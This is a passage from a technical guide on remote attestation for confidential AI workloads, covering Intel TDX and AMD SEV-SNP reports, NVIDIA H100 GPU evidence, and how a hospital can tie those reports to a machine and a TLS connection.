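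Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* defines the level of a whole machine as the combined patch versions of every component that TDX relies on, including the CPU's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) and the TDX Module. An "UpToDate" status therefore doesn't cover the virtual machine's own operating system, the GPU or the model software. Other statuses are for machines that are patched but still need a safer hardware setting, or whose software needs its own protection against a known weakness.

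A machine could also lack the fix for a published flaw for about a year and still be "UpToDate", because a verifier gets the standard version of Intel's data unless it asks for the early one. Intel commonly releases the early version on the day it discloses a vulnerability and the standard version 12 months later. It gives those times for its data on the quoting enclave, but it offers the same two versions of its data on the machine's patch level.

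Intel stops assessing chips for vulnerabilities once they reach the end of their servicing life, but the chips keep their good status until the next round of security updates, which Intel tries to hold twice a year. Clients also can't rely on the list of security advisories that Intel's verification library returns with the status, because Intel has acknowledged that the list may omit advisories about the TDX Module. The status itself is unaffected.

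### How AMD's report differs

On an AMD SEV-SNP machine, such as Azure's confidential H100 machine, a separate security processor inside the chip builds and signs the report without using enclaves. As the virtual machine starts, firmware on this processor hashes everything the hypervisor places in the virtual machine's memory. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the resulting launch measurement goes into every later report. AMD's report has no equivalent of Intel's four runtime registers, so anything the virtual machine loads later needs another form of evidence.

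The debug flag is bit 19 of the guest policy, a set of rules that nobody can change after launch. Another bit allows a migration agent, a second confidential virtual machine that can move the first one to a different server. AMD counts the agent as part of the trusted computing base, so a client that finds this bit set should either ask for the agent's report too or refuse to trust the virtual machine.

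AMD's report lists version numbers for the microcode and the security processor's software but gives no status such as "UpToDate", so the client has to set its own minimum. The report contains several sets of these numbers because an update stays provisional until the hypervisor commits it. In AMD's example, a server that started with firmware 1.51.1 can run 1.51.21 and then return to 1.51.1. A cautious client therefore compares its minimum with the committed version. The hypervisor chooses which version the signing key reflects, but it can't choose one newer than the installed firmware.

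The signing key normally comes from a secret unique to the chip, combined with the version numbers. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that AMD's root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies the chip's signing key. A cloud provider can instead load a key that AMD derives from a secret AMD keeps for that provider. The signature still traces back to AMD, but the key no longer identifies a single chip.

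Like Intel's quote, the report has 64 bytes for data from the virtual machine. The hypervisor can also request a report, but the firmware then fills this field with zeros, so a client that checks its nonce will notice. The hypervisor can also turn signing off, which leaves zeros in place of the signature. Such a report could fool a verifier that reads the measurements before checking the signature.

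### Six decisions about one quote

Suppose the hospital rents an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H100 on 1 October 2026. It sends a nonce, receives a quote, and downloads Intel's early data. The details below are invented, but the checks follow Intel's guidance.

1. The certificates lead to the Intel root that the hospital stored in advance, Intel has revoked none of them, and every signature is valid. The hospital accepts the quote as genuine.
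2. REPORTDATA begins with the hospital's nonce, so the quote is fresh. The hospital accepts it.
3. The lowest byte of TDATTRIBUTES is 01 where it should be 00. Debugging is on, and the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's memory. The hospital rejects the machine.
4. The status is "OutOfDate", and the machine's patch level is dated 12 November 2025. The hospital tolerates late updates unless the missing fix concerns a flaw that exposes memory. Intel published such a flaw on 10 February 2026, after the date of the machine's patch level, so the hospital rejects the machine on this ground too.
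5. MRTD matches the reference value for the provider's current virtual firmware. The hospital accepts it, provided it is willing to trust that firmware.
6. RTMR0, RTMR1 and RTMR2 match the expected boot settings and kernel. The hash of the model-serving program should be in RTMR3, but that register contains only zeros, which means that nothing has extended it. The hospital has no evidence of which program will handle its records, and it rejects the machine.

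Any one of these three failures is enough reason to withhold the records. But Intel's verification library, used with the standard data, would probably have given this quote its best result. The library doesn't check the debug flag or compare the virtual machine's measurements with reference values, because Intel leaves both checks to the client. The standard data would not normally reflect the February flaw until about February 2027.

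The fourth decision could have been different if the machine's patch level had been dated 10 March 2026. The status might still have been "OutOfDate", but the machine would have had the February fix, so the hospital could have accepted it for a limited time while the provider installed later updates. Intel's library returns the date so that clients can write rules like this one.

To fix the other two failures, the provider has to restart the virtual machine with debugging off and add software that records the serving program. The hospital then sends a new nonce and repeats all six checks, since the restart may have changed more than the provider intended.

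### Software that the measurements miss

A provider can publish a valid report that covers only the software that runs in a machine's first few seconds. If the initial memory holds only firmware, AMD's launch measurement covers the firmware but not the kernel, the disk or the programs on it. Measuring the kernel helps only partly, because the provider could still replace a program on an unmeasured disk without changing any hash. One remedy is to include a hash of the disk's contents in the measured boot settings and have the kernel refuse any data that doesn't match.

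Containers, the packaged applications in which providers often run models, cause a similar problem. Many providers manage them with Kubernetes, which starts containers on a group of machines as needed. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a service that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines. Nobody knows when a virtual machine launches which containers will run on it, so the launch measurement can't include them, and two different applications on the same machine have the same attestation. If the company released decryption keys based on that measurement alone, any application on an approved machine could obtain the keys of any other. The company now also requires proof of the container's exact code and start-up options before releasing a key.

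Phala, another provider of confidential machines, has its software record a hash of the container configuration in RTMR3. A client can then check the application directly from the quote. This check depends on the software that writes to the register, so the client also needs to verify the earlier measurements that identify that software.

Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine after it has passed every check, and act with full privileges there. This doesn't change the boot measurements, and memory encryption doesn't protect against someone already inside the machine. Their system adds a kernel module that measures each AI application as it runs. A separate service releases keys only to an approved application, and the kernel blocks attempts to copy the application's memory. They found no measurable slowdown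 beyond that of the confidential virtual machine itself. Some of the system's designers work for the company that sells its main component. The design still depends on the kernel withstanding an administrator with full privileges, which is difficult for an ordinary operating system.

### Firmware and virtual TPMs from the cloud provider

The virtual firmware is the first program to run in the virtual machine, and it often comes from the cloud provider. Malicious firmware could enter false values in RTMR0 and RTMR1, but it couldn't change MRTD, which the hardware fixed before the firmware ran. A matching MRTD therefore shows that the provider is running the firmware it published. If nobody outside the provider has inspected that firmware, the hospital still has to trust the provider's code, which can read its records.

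AMD's report also includes a privilege level. An SEV-SNP virtual machine can have four such levels, and a provider may reserve the most powerful, level 0, for its own firmware while the customer's operating system runs at a weaker one. Software can't claim a more powerful level than its own, so a client that finds level 0 in a report should ask whose software runs at that level.

Some providers add a virtual TPM to record the later stages of boot, which can make up for AMD's lack of runtime registers. Because a virtual TPM is software, a provider that runs it in the hypervisor can make it sign any measurements. If it runs inside the confidential virtual machine instead, the hardware's launch measurement can cover its code. The client then needs a link between the hardware report and the virtual TPM's report, such as a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the hardware report's free field.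 A certificate from the cloud provider, like those Microsoft issues for virtual TPMs on Azure, does not supply this link because it shows only that the provider vouches for the key.

### Who runs the verifier

Anyone can verify a TDX quote, and Intel lets whoever verifies it decide what to check, so a bare "pass" from the provider's own verifier is hard to interpret. The provider might be ignoring the debug flag or accepting machines that are a year out of date, and the client would see the same result. The client should ask for the quote and the provider's rules, then repeat the checks on its own computer.

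Even a verifier on the hospital's computer may depend on the provider for its data. Intel's terms forbid production systems from contacting Intel for every check, so organisations keep local copies of its certificates and patch lists. The provider can't alter these copies, because Intel signs them, but it could supply an old one until it expires, currently 30 days after download. The hospital can keep its own copies or require a minimum edition number for the patch data.

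An outside verifier such as Intel Trust Authority relies on NVIDIA to check the GPU's evidence. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns an error and no attestation result. Running NVIDIA's verifier locally reduces this risk, but it still needs reference values and certificate checks from NVIDIA. The hospital's software should treat any such error as a failed check. Otherwise, a provider could get a bad machine accepted by blocking the connection to the verifier.

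## Checking the accelerator and its firmware

After accepting the confidential virtual machine, the hospital has to check the GPU that will process its records. Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, a GPU contains several small processors that schedule work, control which memory each task can use, and turn on the protections. Firmware on these processors may be able to read everything the GPU decrypts, so the hospital needs to know who wrote it and which version is running.

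### What altered firmware can do

*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the danger on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. Researchers had designed several TEEs to protect data on GPUs like these by encrypting it on its way in and isolating it in protected memory. To keep the trusted computing base small, the designs left out the processor that manages the GPU. But that processor can access protected memory, and nothing checks the firmware that the operating system loads onto it. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore load altered firmware, wait for the GPU to decrypt the data, and copy it, even if the encryption and isolation work as designed.

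Hasan (2025) reports in *FAARM* that this theft runs at over 40 megabytes per second and that altered firmware can also change a model's answers. He proposes that more privileged software on the CPU check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, refuse old versions, and lock the firmware in place after the check. In his tests, these measures blocked every attack and took about 1.6 milliseconds. However, he simulated the whole system in software, so the tests don't show that a real chip would enforce the lock.

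Such a check also makes the trusted computing base much larger. Lu and colleagues count about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with about 5,000 in the original TEE design. A signature shows who issued the code, but the code may still contain flaws.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an attacker can't simply load their own. The hospital still needs evidence that the GPU it rents is genuine and started with signed firmware.

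### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed more of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They added recording code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's software, watched the traffic between that software and an H100, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not see inside the chip, so they inferred some of what its processors do.

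| Processor | Main job |
|---|---|
| External root of trust (on some boards) | Controls the board's flash memory and checks the FSP's firmware |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first on the GPU itself and checks the firmware for the GSP |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees keys with the driver |
| SEC2 | Decrypts and checks data and commands sent to the GPU |

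The order in the table comes from an answer in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...*, which Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer. The GPU starts as follows:

1. The external chip, if the board has one, checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP then checks it again, using code in read-only memory.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running in the confidential virtual machine, places two pieces of GSP firmware in memory that the provider can read and change. It sends the FSP the address of the first piece, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
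3. The FSP copies the first piece and checks the signature before letting it run.
4. The first piece copies the second into the GPU's memory and checks it too. The second piece is the resource manager, which runs the GPU from then on.

NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with its driver so that it can update both together. The firmware therefore passes through memory that a dishonest provider controls, as on the Mali GPUs, but NVIDIA's GPU checks what it receives. The provider gains nothing by changing the original after the FSP has copied it.

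The FSP must also check that the public key is NVIDIA's, since an attacker could otherwise sign altered firmware and send their own key with it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* covers the signature check in some detail but leaves out this step. A client has to trust NVIDIA to have implemented it properly.

The provider chooses whether the GPU starts in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA, a mode change takes effect only after a reset, and when the GPU restarts, its firmware erases the memory and sets up a firewall before opening the PCIe connection. So a provider can't turn the protection off during a job and find the hospital's records still in memory.

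The driver and the GSP also use SPDM to agree on a master secret, from which they derive the keys that protect their traffic. Gu and colleagues found 44 such keys on the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data between the CPU and the GPU. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, because each direction of transfer uses separate keys for the operating system and for ordinary programs. An attacker who obtained one of the 44 keys could read only the traffic it protects, but the driver knows the master secret and can derive them all.

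### Five certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device key, into fuses in each GPU and keeps the matching public key to make a certificate. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it produces by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so a GPU that starts with altered firmware can't keep using the key from its last good start. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

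The complete chain has five certificates:

| Certificate | Signed by | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's device key | The GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's model authority | The driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | The driver |
| Root | Itself | The driver, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy |

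A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate and a complete set of false certificates below it. The verifier therefore has to replace the supplied root with its own copy, so that it would reject such a chain.

A correct chain may still include a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked, for example because someone extracted a GPU's key. The verifier therefore checks each certificate's status with NVIDIA through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The request contains a nonce so that a provider can't replay a response from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a verifier's result, includes a warning for certificates that NVIDIA has revoked with the reason "hold". The hospital should decide in advance how to handle that warning, and the cautious choice is to withhold the records until NVIDIA clears the certificate.

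The sources disagree about which processor signs the report. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's patents that SEC2 does, but note that the FSP signs it according to an NVIDIA talk. According to the answer in the forum thread, an isolated part of the GSP signs it. Gu and colleagues consider the question unimportant for security because the client has to trust all three processors. The difference would matter if someone found a flaw in one of them, because clients could not tell from public information whether the flaw exposed the signing key.

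### Comparing 64 records with two files

An H100's attestation report has space for 64 measurement records. Each record contains a hash of, for example, a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. A separate part of the report identifies the driver and VBIOS versions (the VBIOS is the firmware stored on the GPU's board). The GPU has far too many registers and too much memory to measure everything, so NVIDIA chose the parts it considers most important for security.

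NVIDIA publishes the reference values in Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) files. The driver and the VBIOS have separate files because NVIDIA releases them at different times. The verifier uses them as follows:

1. It checks the report's signature and nonce, and reads the two version numbers.
2. It downloads the RIM file for each version from NVIDIA's RIM service.
3. It checks each file's format, signature and certificates, again using its own copy of the root certificate and asking NVIDIA about revocations.
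4. It confirms that the two files don't both give a value for the same record.
5. It compares the records with the values that the files allow. If any of them differs, the GPU fails.

This procedure can accept old firmware with known security holes, because the verifier looks up the reference values for whichever versions are listed in the report. An old VBIOS has its own genuine RIM file, and its measurements will match that file, so it passes unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the file or revoked its certificate. The hospital therefore has to set its own minimum versions and compare them with the version numbers in the result.

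A match also shows only that NVIDIA approved the firmware. Most of the firmware is closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect it or easily work out the correct hashes themselves. The hospital could ask someone else to rebuild a virtual machine from public code and compare the result, but for the GPU's firmware it has to rely on NVIDIA's quality control.

If every check succeeds, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all programs from running on the GPU until then. According to NVIDIA, users can also turn on the ready state by hand, and in development mode it is already on when the GPU starts, even though a GPU in that mode fails attestation. The ready state therefore doesn't prove that the checks succeeded, and a provider's statement that its GPUs are "ready" cannot replace the signed reports.

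### Counting the evidence for eight GPUs

The table compares the evidence from one H100 with that from a server with eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode, where one virtual machine uses all of them.

| Evidence | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation reports | 1 | 8 |
| Measurement records | Up to 64 | Up to 512 |
| Certificates in the GPUs' chains | 5 | 40, many of them repeated |
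| Reports from the switch chips | None | 4 |
| CPU attestation reports | 1 | 1 |

The hospital needs all 13 reports to pass, because every GPU and switch handles data derived from the patient records. Seven good GPUs cannot protect the data sent to the eighth. The hospital should also check that the eight GPU reports identify eight different GPUs, since one good GPU could otherwise produce several of them.

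Because one driver controls all eight GPUs, the verifier needs only one driver RIM file. Each GPU stores its own VBIOS, so the versions can differ if an update fails on one board. According to Gu and colleagues, this mode initially required VBIOS version 96.00.BC.00.01 or later. By August 2025, NVIDIA had raised the minimum to the 96.00.D9 series.

Suppose seven GPUs run the newer VBIOS version and the eighth still runs the older one. Both versions are genuine and each matches its own RIM file, so all eight reports could pass. A hospital that follows NVIDIA's August 2025 minimum should reject the server, but it will notice the older version only if it reads the VBIOS version in every GPU's result, because a single "pass" for the whole server would hide it.

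The hospital should repeat attestation after every restart and also from time to time between restarts, since NVIDIA recommends regular attestation.

### NVIDIA's remote and local verifiers

Few clients will want to write their own verifier for these checks. NVIDIA offers one as an online service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), and another as a program that customers can run locally. It calls the online service the primary method and suggests the local program for machines without an internet connection. It warns that a local check may use outdated revocation data, and that someone may have tampered with the verifier itself.

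The local program often runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and its result is then only as reliable as that machine. With NRAS, the hospital can submit the GPU's report from its own computer and read the result there. The hospital then has to trust NVIDIA to run the service correctly, but it already trusts NVIDIA for the chip, the firmware and the reference values.

The two verifiers have not always returned the same information. For version 1.0 of their output, NVIDIA lists separate sets of claims (the individual statements in a result). For version 3.0, it has one list for NRAS and the software kits customers use to build attestation into their own programs.

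| Claim in the result | Local, version 1.0 | NRAS, version 1.0 | Both, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonce matches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The report's signature is valid | Yes, as part of a combined claim | Yes | Yes |
| The measurements match the RIM files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which records do not match | No | Yes | No |
| Whether debugging is on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether secure boot is on | No | Yes | Yes |
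| Driver and VBIOS version numbers | No, only whether they match the system's | Yes | Yes |
| The revocation answer is fresh | Yes | No | Yes |
| Why NVIDIA revoked a certificate | No | No | Yes |

A client using the old local output could therefore learn that the measurements matched, but not which version they matched or whether debugging was on. Version 3.0 reports both. It also gives a single overall result, but a hospital that sets its own minimum versions still has to read the individual claims.

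The older NRAS output listed the records that failed to match, but version 3.0 does not. The cause of a failure could be anything from a mismatched software package to an attack, and the list helps an engineer work out which. The omission matters less to the hospital, which should withhold its records whatever the cause and leave the provider to investigate.

Software also has to treat missing information as a failure. NVIDIA has separate claims for whether the verifier downloaded each RIM file and whether it read the measurements in it. A program that looks only for claims marked "false" may accept a result in which the comparison never took place. The hospital's program should require every claim it depends on to be present and to have the right value.

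### The driver that the GPU does not measure

The GPU's report does not cover NVIDIA's driver, despite what the name "driver RIM" suggests. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a developer describes changing the driver's code for another project, then compiling and loading it. The comparison with the RIM files still succeeded.

The reply explained that the driver carries firmware for the GPU's small processors and loads it onto the GPU at startup. The GPU measures this firmware, along with the VBIOS and its fuses. The driver runs on the CPU, where the GPU can't measure it, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check it directly.

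| Software | Where it runs | Which evidence covers it |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | GPU | The GPU's report, with the VBIOS RIM file |
| Firmware that the driver loads | GPU | The GPU's report, with the driver RIM file |
| The driver | CPU | The CPU's evidence, if the virtual machine measures it |
| CUDA libraries (NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs) | CPU | The CPU's evidence, if the virtual machine measures them |
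| Model-serving program | CPU | The CPU's evidence, if the virtual machine measures it |

This gap is serious because the driver negotiates the master secret with the GPU. A malicious driver could pass the keys to the provider, who could then decrypt the records as they crossed the bounce buffer. The GPU would still behave correctly, and all 64 of its measurements would match. The driver could also copy the records directly, because it runs with full privileges in the virtual machine where they are unencrypted.

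The developer concluded that the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver, and suggested two Linux features for this. The first, dm-verity, provides the disk check described earlier, in which the kernel rejects any data that doesn't match a measured hash. The second, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), can measure individual files as the operating system loads them.

The hospital needs to know whether it can trace the driver from the CPU's report, so it should ask the provider which measurement covers the driver's file and how to reproduce that measurement. If the provider can point only to the GPU's "driver" measurement, it has misunderstood its own evidence, and the hospital has no assurance about the program that holds the keys.

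The GPU's report identifies the firmware that was in place when the GPU started, but not the model that someone loads afterwards or the programs that process the prompts. The virtual machine sends both to the GPU, so the hospital has to verify them in the virtual machine.

### What the provider can still see

A GPU can pass every check and still leak information through the connections it leaves open. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100, starting with its control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure and monitor the GPU. The provider's host can normally read many of these registers over PCIe.

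Confidential mode turns on a filter that is supposed to hide most of the registers. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte address range in steps of four bytes, once with confidential mode off and once with it on. Each scan took 4,194,304 reads.

| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
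| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The filter therefore hides almost every register. NVIDIA leaves some open so that the provider can manage the hardware, but it hasn't published what most of them do. Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain the 1,042 that still return values. They did not show that any of these reveals a secret. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show whether the provider could change a setting by writing to one.

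They then examined the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU and found six paths, each with its own protection method. NVIDIA had built the paths at different times for different purposes and had to adapt each one separately for confidential mode.

| What travels on the path | Protection found | What the provider might still see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP and its replies | Contents encrypted | See queue information, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
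| Memory transfers with the GSP | Contents encrypted | Tell large transfers from small ones by their timing |
| Notices of memory errors | Contents encrypted | See when the GPU records an error |
| Commands for moving memory between the CPU and GPU | Mostly encrypted, but the set-up commands are only signed | See and alter the queue of set-up commands |
| Orders to erase GPU memory | Signed but not encrypted | Read the orders and change the signal that the work is done |
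| CUDA programs and their data | Not established | Not established |

On the first path, the driver and the GSP encrypt the body of each command but leave the information around it readable, including counters that show which command comes next. A provider could guess a command's type from its number of parts. It might also get the GSP to repeat or skip a command by changing the counters, although it couldn't write a new one without the key.

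The timing evidence for the second path came from 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time because most of that time was spent sending the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A provider could therefore estimate how much data was moving, but not what it contained. Gu and colleagues suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

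The provider can read and alter SEC2's progress signals on the fourth and fifth paths because SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but can't encrypt. A false signal might cause the driver to treat some memory as erased when the GPU had not erased it. Gu and colleagues did not carry out such an attack. They expect SEC2 to reject altered commands on the fourth path because the signatures would no longer match.

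The sixth path matters most to the hospital because it carries the patient records and the model's weights. Gu and colleagues could say the least about this path because NVIDIA has not released the source code of the CUDA libraries. They saw the libraries collect encryption keys from the driver and call standard encryption functions. This is consistent with NVIDIA's statement that it encrypts the data, but they couldn't follow each piece of data to confirm it.

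None of the tests recovered patient data, prompts or weights, but they suggest that the provider can observe some of the GPU's activity and perhaps interfere with it. These exposures come from the design of NVIDIA's software and hardware, so even a genuine, fully approved H100 has them, and they don't show up as a wrong measurement.

Gu and colleagues tested a single server with AMD processors and eight H100s, using one VBIOS version and two driver versions, 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. NVIDIA has since released newer drivers. The researchers could assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, so they did not test traffic between GPUs. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their 2026 conference paper mentions no reply. They noticed that recent drivers use separate keys for commands to erase memory, including an encryption key that is not yet used, and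 they speculate that NVIDIA may intend to encrypt those commands later.

### Blackwell and later hardware

The hospital's checks are much the same on Blackwell, although sources differ on how the GPU starts. The Linux kernel documentation describes one sequence for both Hopper and Blackwell, in which the FSP checks the first piece of firmware and SEC2 is not involved. Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's driver code that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also start the GSP. Both accounts may be right if the hardware allows either sequence. The Linux documentation covers a different driver from the one Gu and colleagues studied, and warns that its details may change.

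In August 2025, NVIDIA required version 2.6.0 or later of its local verifier for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, compared with 2.5.0 for Hopper. NVIDIA's list of claims still says the architecture check accepts only Hopper and the older Ampere generation. That description may be outdated, since Intel lists the B200 among the GPUs that its own verifier service can attest, singly or in groups. A hospital renting Blackwell GPUs should run a trial attestation before building software that relies on the documentation.

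Later servers will also produce more kinds of evidence. NVIDIA has added SPDM-based attestation to its NVLink 6 switch chips and to several network cards. It publishes reference values for them in a newer format called CoRIM, so a verifier that supports only the GPU's RIM files can't check these devices.

A larger change will come when GPUs can exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues report that Linux first supported the necessary device authentication and link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026, and that more support will follow. A trusted component on the CPU will then check the GPU's identity and measurements and pass the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to admit the GPU.

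Direct access should remove some of the weaknesses in the six paths, because the hardware will encrypt the whole connection and programmers will no longer have to protect each kind of data separately. It also makes the firmware check more important. At present, a GPU with malicious firmware can read only what the virtual machine sends it. With direct access, a malicious GPU that the virtual machine had admitted could also read any private memory the virtual machine had opened to it.

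## Tying the reports to one machine and one connection

If the CPU's and GPU's reports both pass every check, the hospital knows that a sound confidential virtual machine and a sound H100 each exist somewhere. It doesn't yet know whether the two are working together, or whether either is at the other end of the connection that will carry its records. It still needs evidence that links the CPU to the GPU, and evidence that links that machine to the connection.

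### Linking the GPU to the CPU

The GPU's report does not identify the CPU that controls the GPU, and the CPU's hardware does not measure the GPU. Sending both the same nonce shows only that their reports are recent, not that they come from the same machine.

A dishonest provider could exploit this with two servers. Server A has an H100 in confidential mode, and server B has a GPU with its protections off. Altered software on server B forwards the hospital's nonce to server A, returns the report from A's GPU, and sends the patient records to B's GPU. The report has a valid signature, the right nonce and approved measurements. TEE.fail, a physical attack covered later, reused another computer's GPU report in much this way.

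NVIDIA's driver can rule this out. When the driver and the GPU agree on session keys over SPDM, the GPU signs the exchange with a private key authenticated by its certificates, so the driver can identify the GPU that holds the other copy of the keys. Software in the virtual machine then requests a report containing the nonce and confirms that the report comes from the same GPU. If the provider instead forwarded the whole key exchange to server A, the records would be encrypted on their way to A's GPU, so they would be safe, though the transfer would be slow.

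The hospital never sees the session keys or the traffic between the chips, so it can't make this comparison itself and has to trust the virtual machine to do it. This is another reason for the CPU's report to cover both the driver and the program that checks the GPU.

### Linking the machine to the hospital

The second link uses the 64 bytes of free space in the CPU's report. Software in the confidential virtual machine generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key in the report. The hospital then encrypts its records so that only the holder of the private key can read them.

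The protocol below also ties in the GPU. Here n is the hospital's nonce, pk is the public key, G is the GPU's report, and H is the hash function SHA-512, which outputs 64 bytes.

1. The hospital sends n to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine generates the key pair, sends n to its GPU and receives G.
3. It computes d = H(n || pk || G) and obtains a CPU report, Q, with d in the free space.
4. It sends pk, G and Q to the hospital.
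5. The hospital checks Q, including the measurements of the driver and of the program that holds the private key. It recomputes d from its own n and the pk and G it received, compares the result with the value in Q, and then checks G.
6. If everything matches, the hospital chooses a new secret key, encrypts the records with it, and encrypts that key with pk. The virtual machine uses the same secret key to encrypt the summaries it sends back.

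On a server with eight GPUs, G stands for the whole list of GPU and switch reports. The table shows how the protocol handles different kinds of interference.

| What the provider does | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaces pk with a key of its own | The hospital's value of d differs from the one in Q, and it stops |
| Replaces G with another GPU's report on the way to the hospital | Again d differs, and the hospital stops |
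| Runs altered software that hands over the private key | The measurements in Q differ, if they cover that software |
| Forwards every message to a genuine machine and back | All checks pass, but only the genuine machine can read the records |
| Extracts the private key through a flaw in the machine | All checks pass, and the provider can read the records |

A hospital that checked only the nonce would miss the first kind of interference. The provider could send a genuine report with its own public key, and the hospital would then encrypt the records in a way that lets the provider read them. The case in the last row is harder to deal with, and most of the dispute over attested connections is about it.

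### Releasing a key

Model weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so their owner would rather not send them again to every machine that starts. The owner can instead store them encrypted near the machine and send only the key, once the machine has passed attestation. Confidential AI describes this for an owner who licenses a model to a customer:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, and the customer stores the encrypted copy.
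2. The owner gives the decryption key to a key broker, along with a policy that specifies which program may have it.
3. The machine that will run the model sends its attestation evidence to the broker.
4. The broker checks the evidence against the policy and releases the key.
5. The machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The customer has the encrypted weights from the start but can't read them. A hospital could protect stored records the same way. The method also works after restarts, because each replacement machine can attest and get the key again.

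In Kubernetes, the container that fetches a secret starts before the container that will use it, so the broker has to decide whether to release the secret to a program that isn't running yet. In Confidential AI's design, the broker runs in its own confidential virtual machine, which the owner should verify before giving it the key.

Key release depends on the link described above. A broker that checked only a nonce might give the key for the weights to anyone who forwarded a genuine machine's report. The broker should therefore encrypt that key to a public key in the report. The owner can't take back a released key. If the machine later turns out to have a serious flaw, the owner can refuse future requests, but the machine may already have decrypted all the weights.

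### Attestation over TLS

Web services normally protect connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". Attested TLS adds attestation to this protocol, giving the hospital an attested channel, which is an encrypted connection whose keys are tied to an attestation report.

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. The current version, TLS 1.3, works roughly as follows:

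1. The client chooses a secret number x and sends the value gˣ in a message called ClientHello.
2. The server chooses a secret number y and replies with gʸ in ServerHello. Each side combines its own secret with the other's value to get the same shared secret, gˣʸ.
3. The server sends its certificate, then a signature over the messages so far, called CertificateVerify.
4. Each side sends a Finished message, which confirms that both saw the same handshake.
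5. The client sends its data, encrypted with an application key. Both sides derive this key from the shared secret and the handshake messages up to the server's Finished.

To illustrate the second step with small numbers, let g be 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If x is 4, the client sends 4, because 5⁴ is 625, which leaves a remainder of 4. If y is 3, the server sends 10. The client raises 10 to the power 4, the server raises 4 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 18. Real values are so large that an eavesdropper who sees the two numbers sent has no feasible way to find the shared one.

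An attacker who can change the messages might choose the secret number 5 and send 20 to both sides. The client then computes 12 and the server computes 19. The attacker can compute both numbers, and could therefore decrypt everything and pass it on. TLS prevents this with the signature in the third step, which covers the values that the server sent and received. These differ from the client's values, so the client's check of the signature fails. The attacker would need the server's private signing key to pass this check.

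A server can produce its attestation evidence before, during or after the handshake. Evidence produced before the handshake may be old. Evidence produced during it can include the client's nonce, but the server has to send it before the application key exists. Evidence produced afterwards can be tied to the finished connection, but this requires an extra exchange, and the client's software has to hold back all sensitive data until that exchange is over.

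| Method | What can tie the evidence to the client's data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Key release | A public key in the report | Anyone who steals the private key can read the released key |
| Attestation during the TLS handshake | Nonces, public keys and early handshake values | The application key does not exist yet |
| Attestation after the TLS handshake | A value derived from the finished connection's secrets | The client must wait before sending data |

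### Diversion attacks

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led most of the formal analysis of attested TLS. He and his colleagues model each protocol in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. ProVerif assumes that the encryption is perfect, so any attack it finds comes from the protocol's design.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS, which produces attestation evidence before the handshake, and TLS-a, a draft internet standard that produces it during the handshake. In both, the server sends this evidence in place of its usual certificate and signs the handshake with a temporary key.

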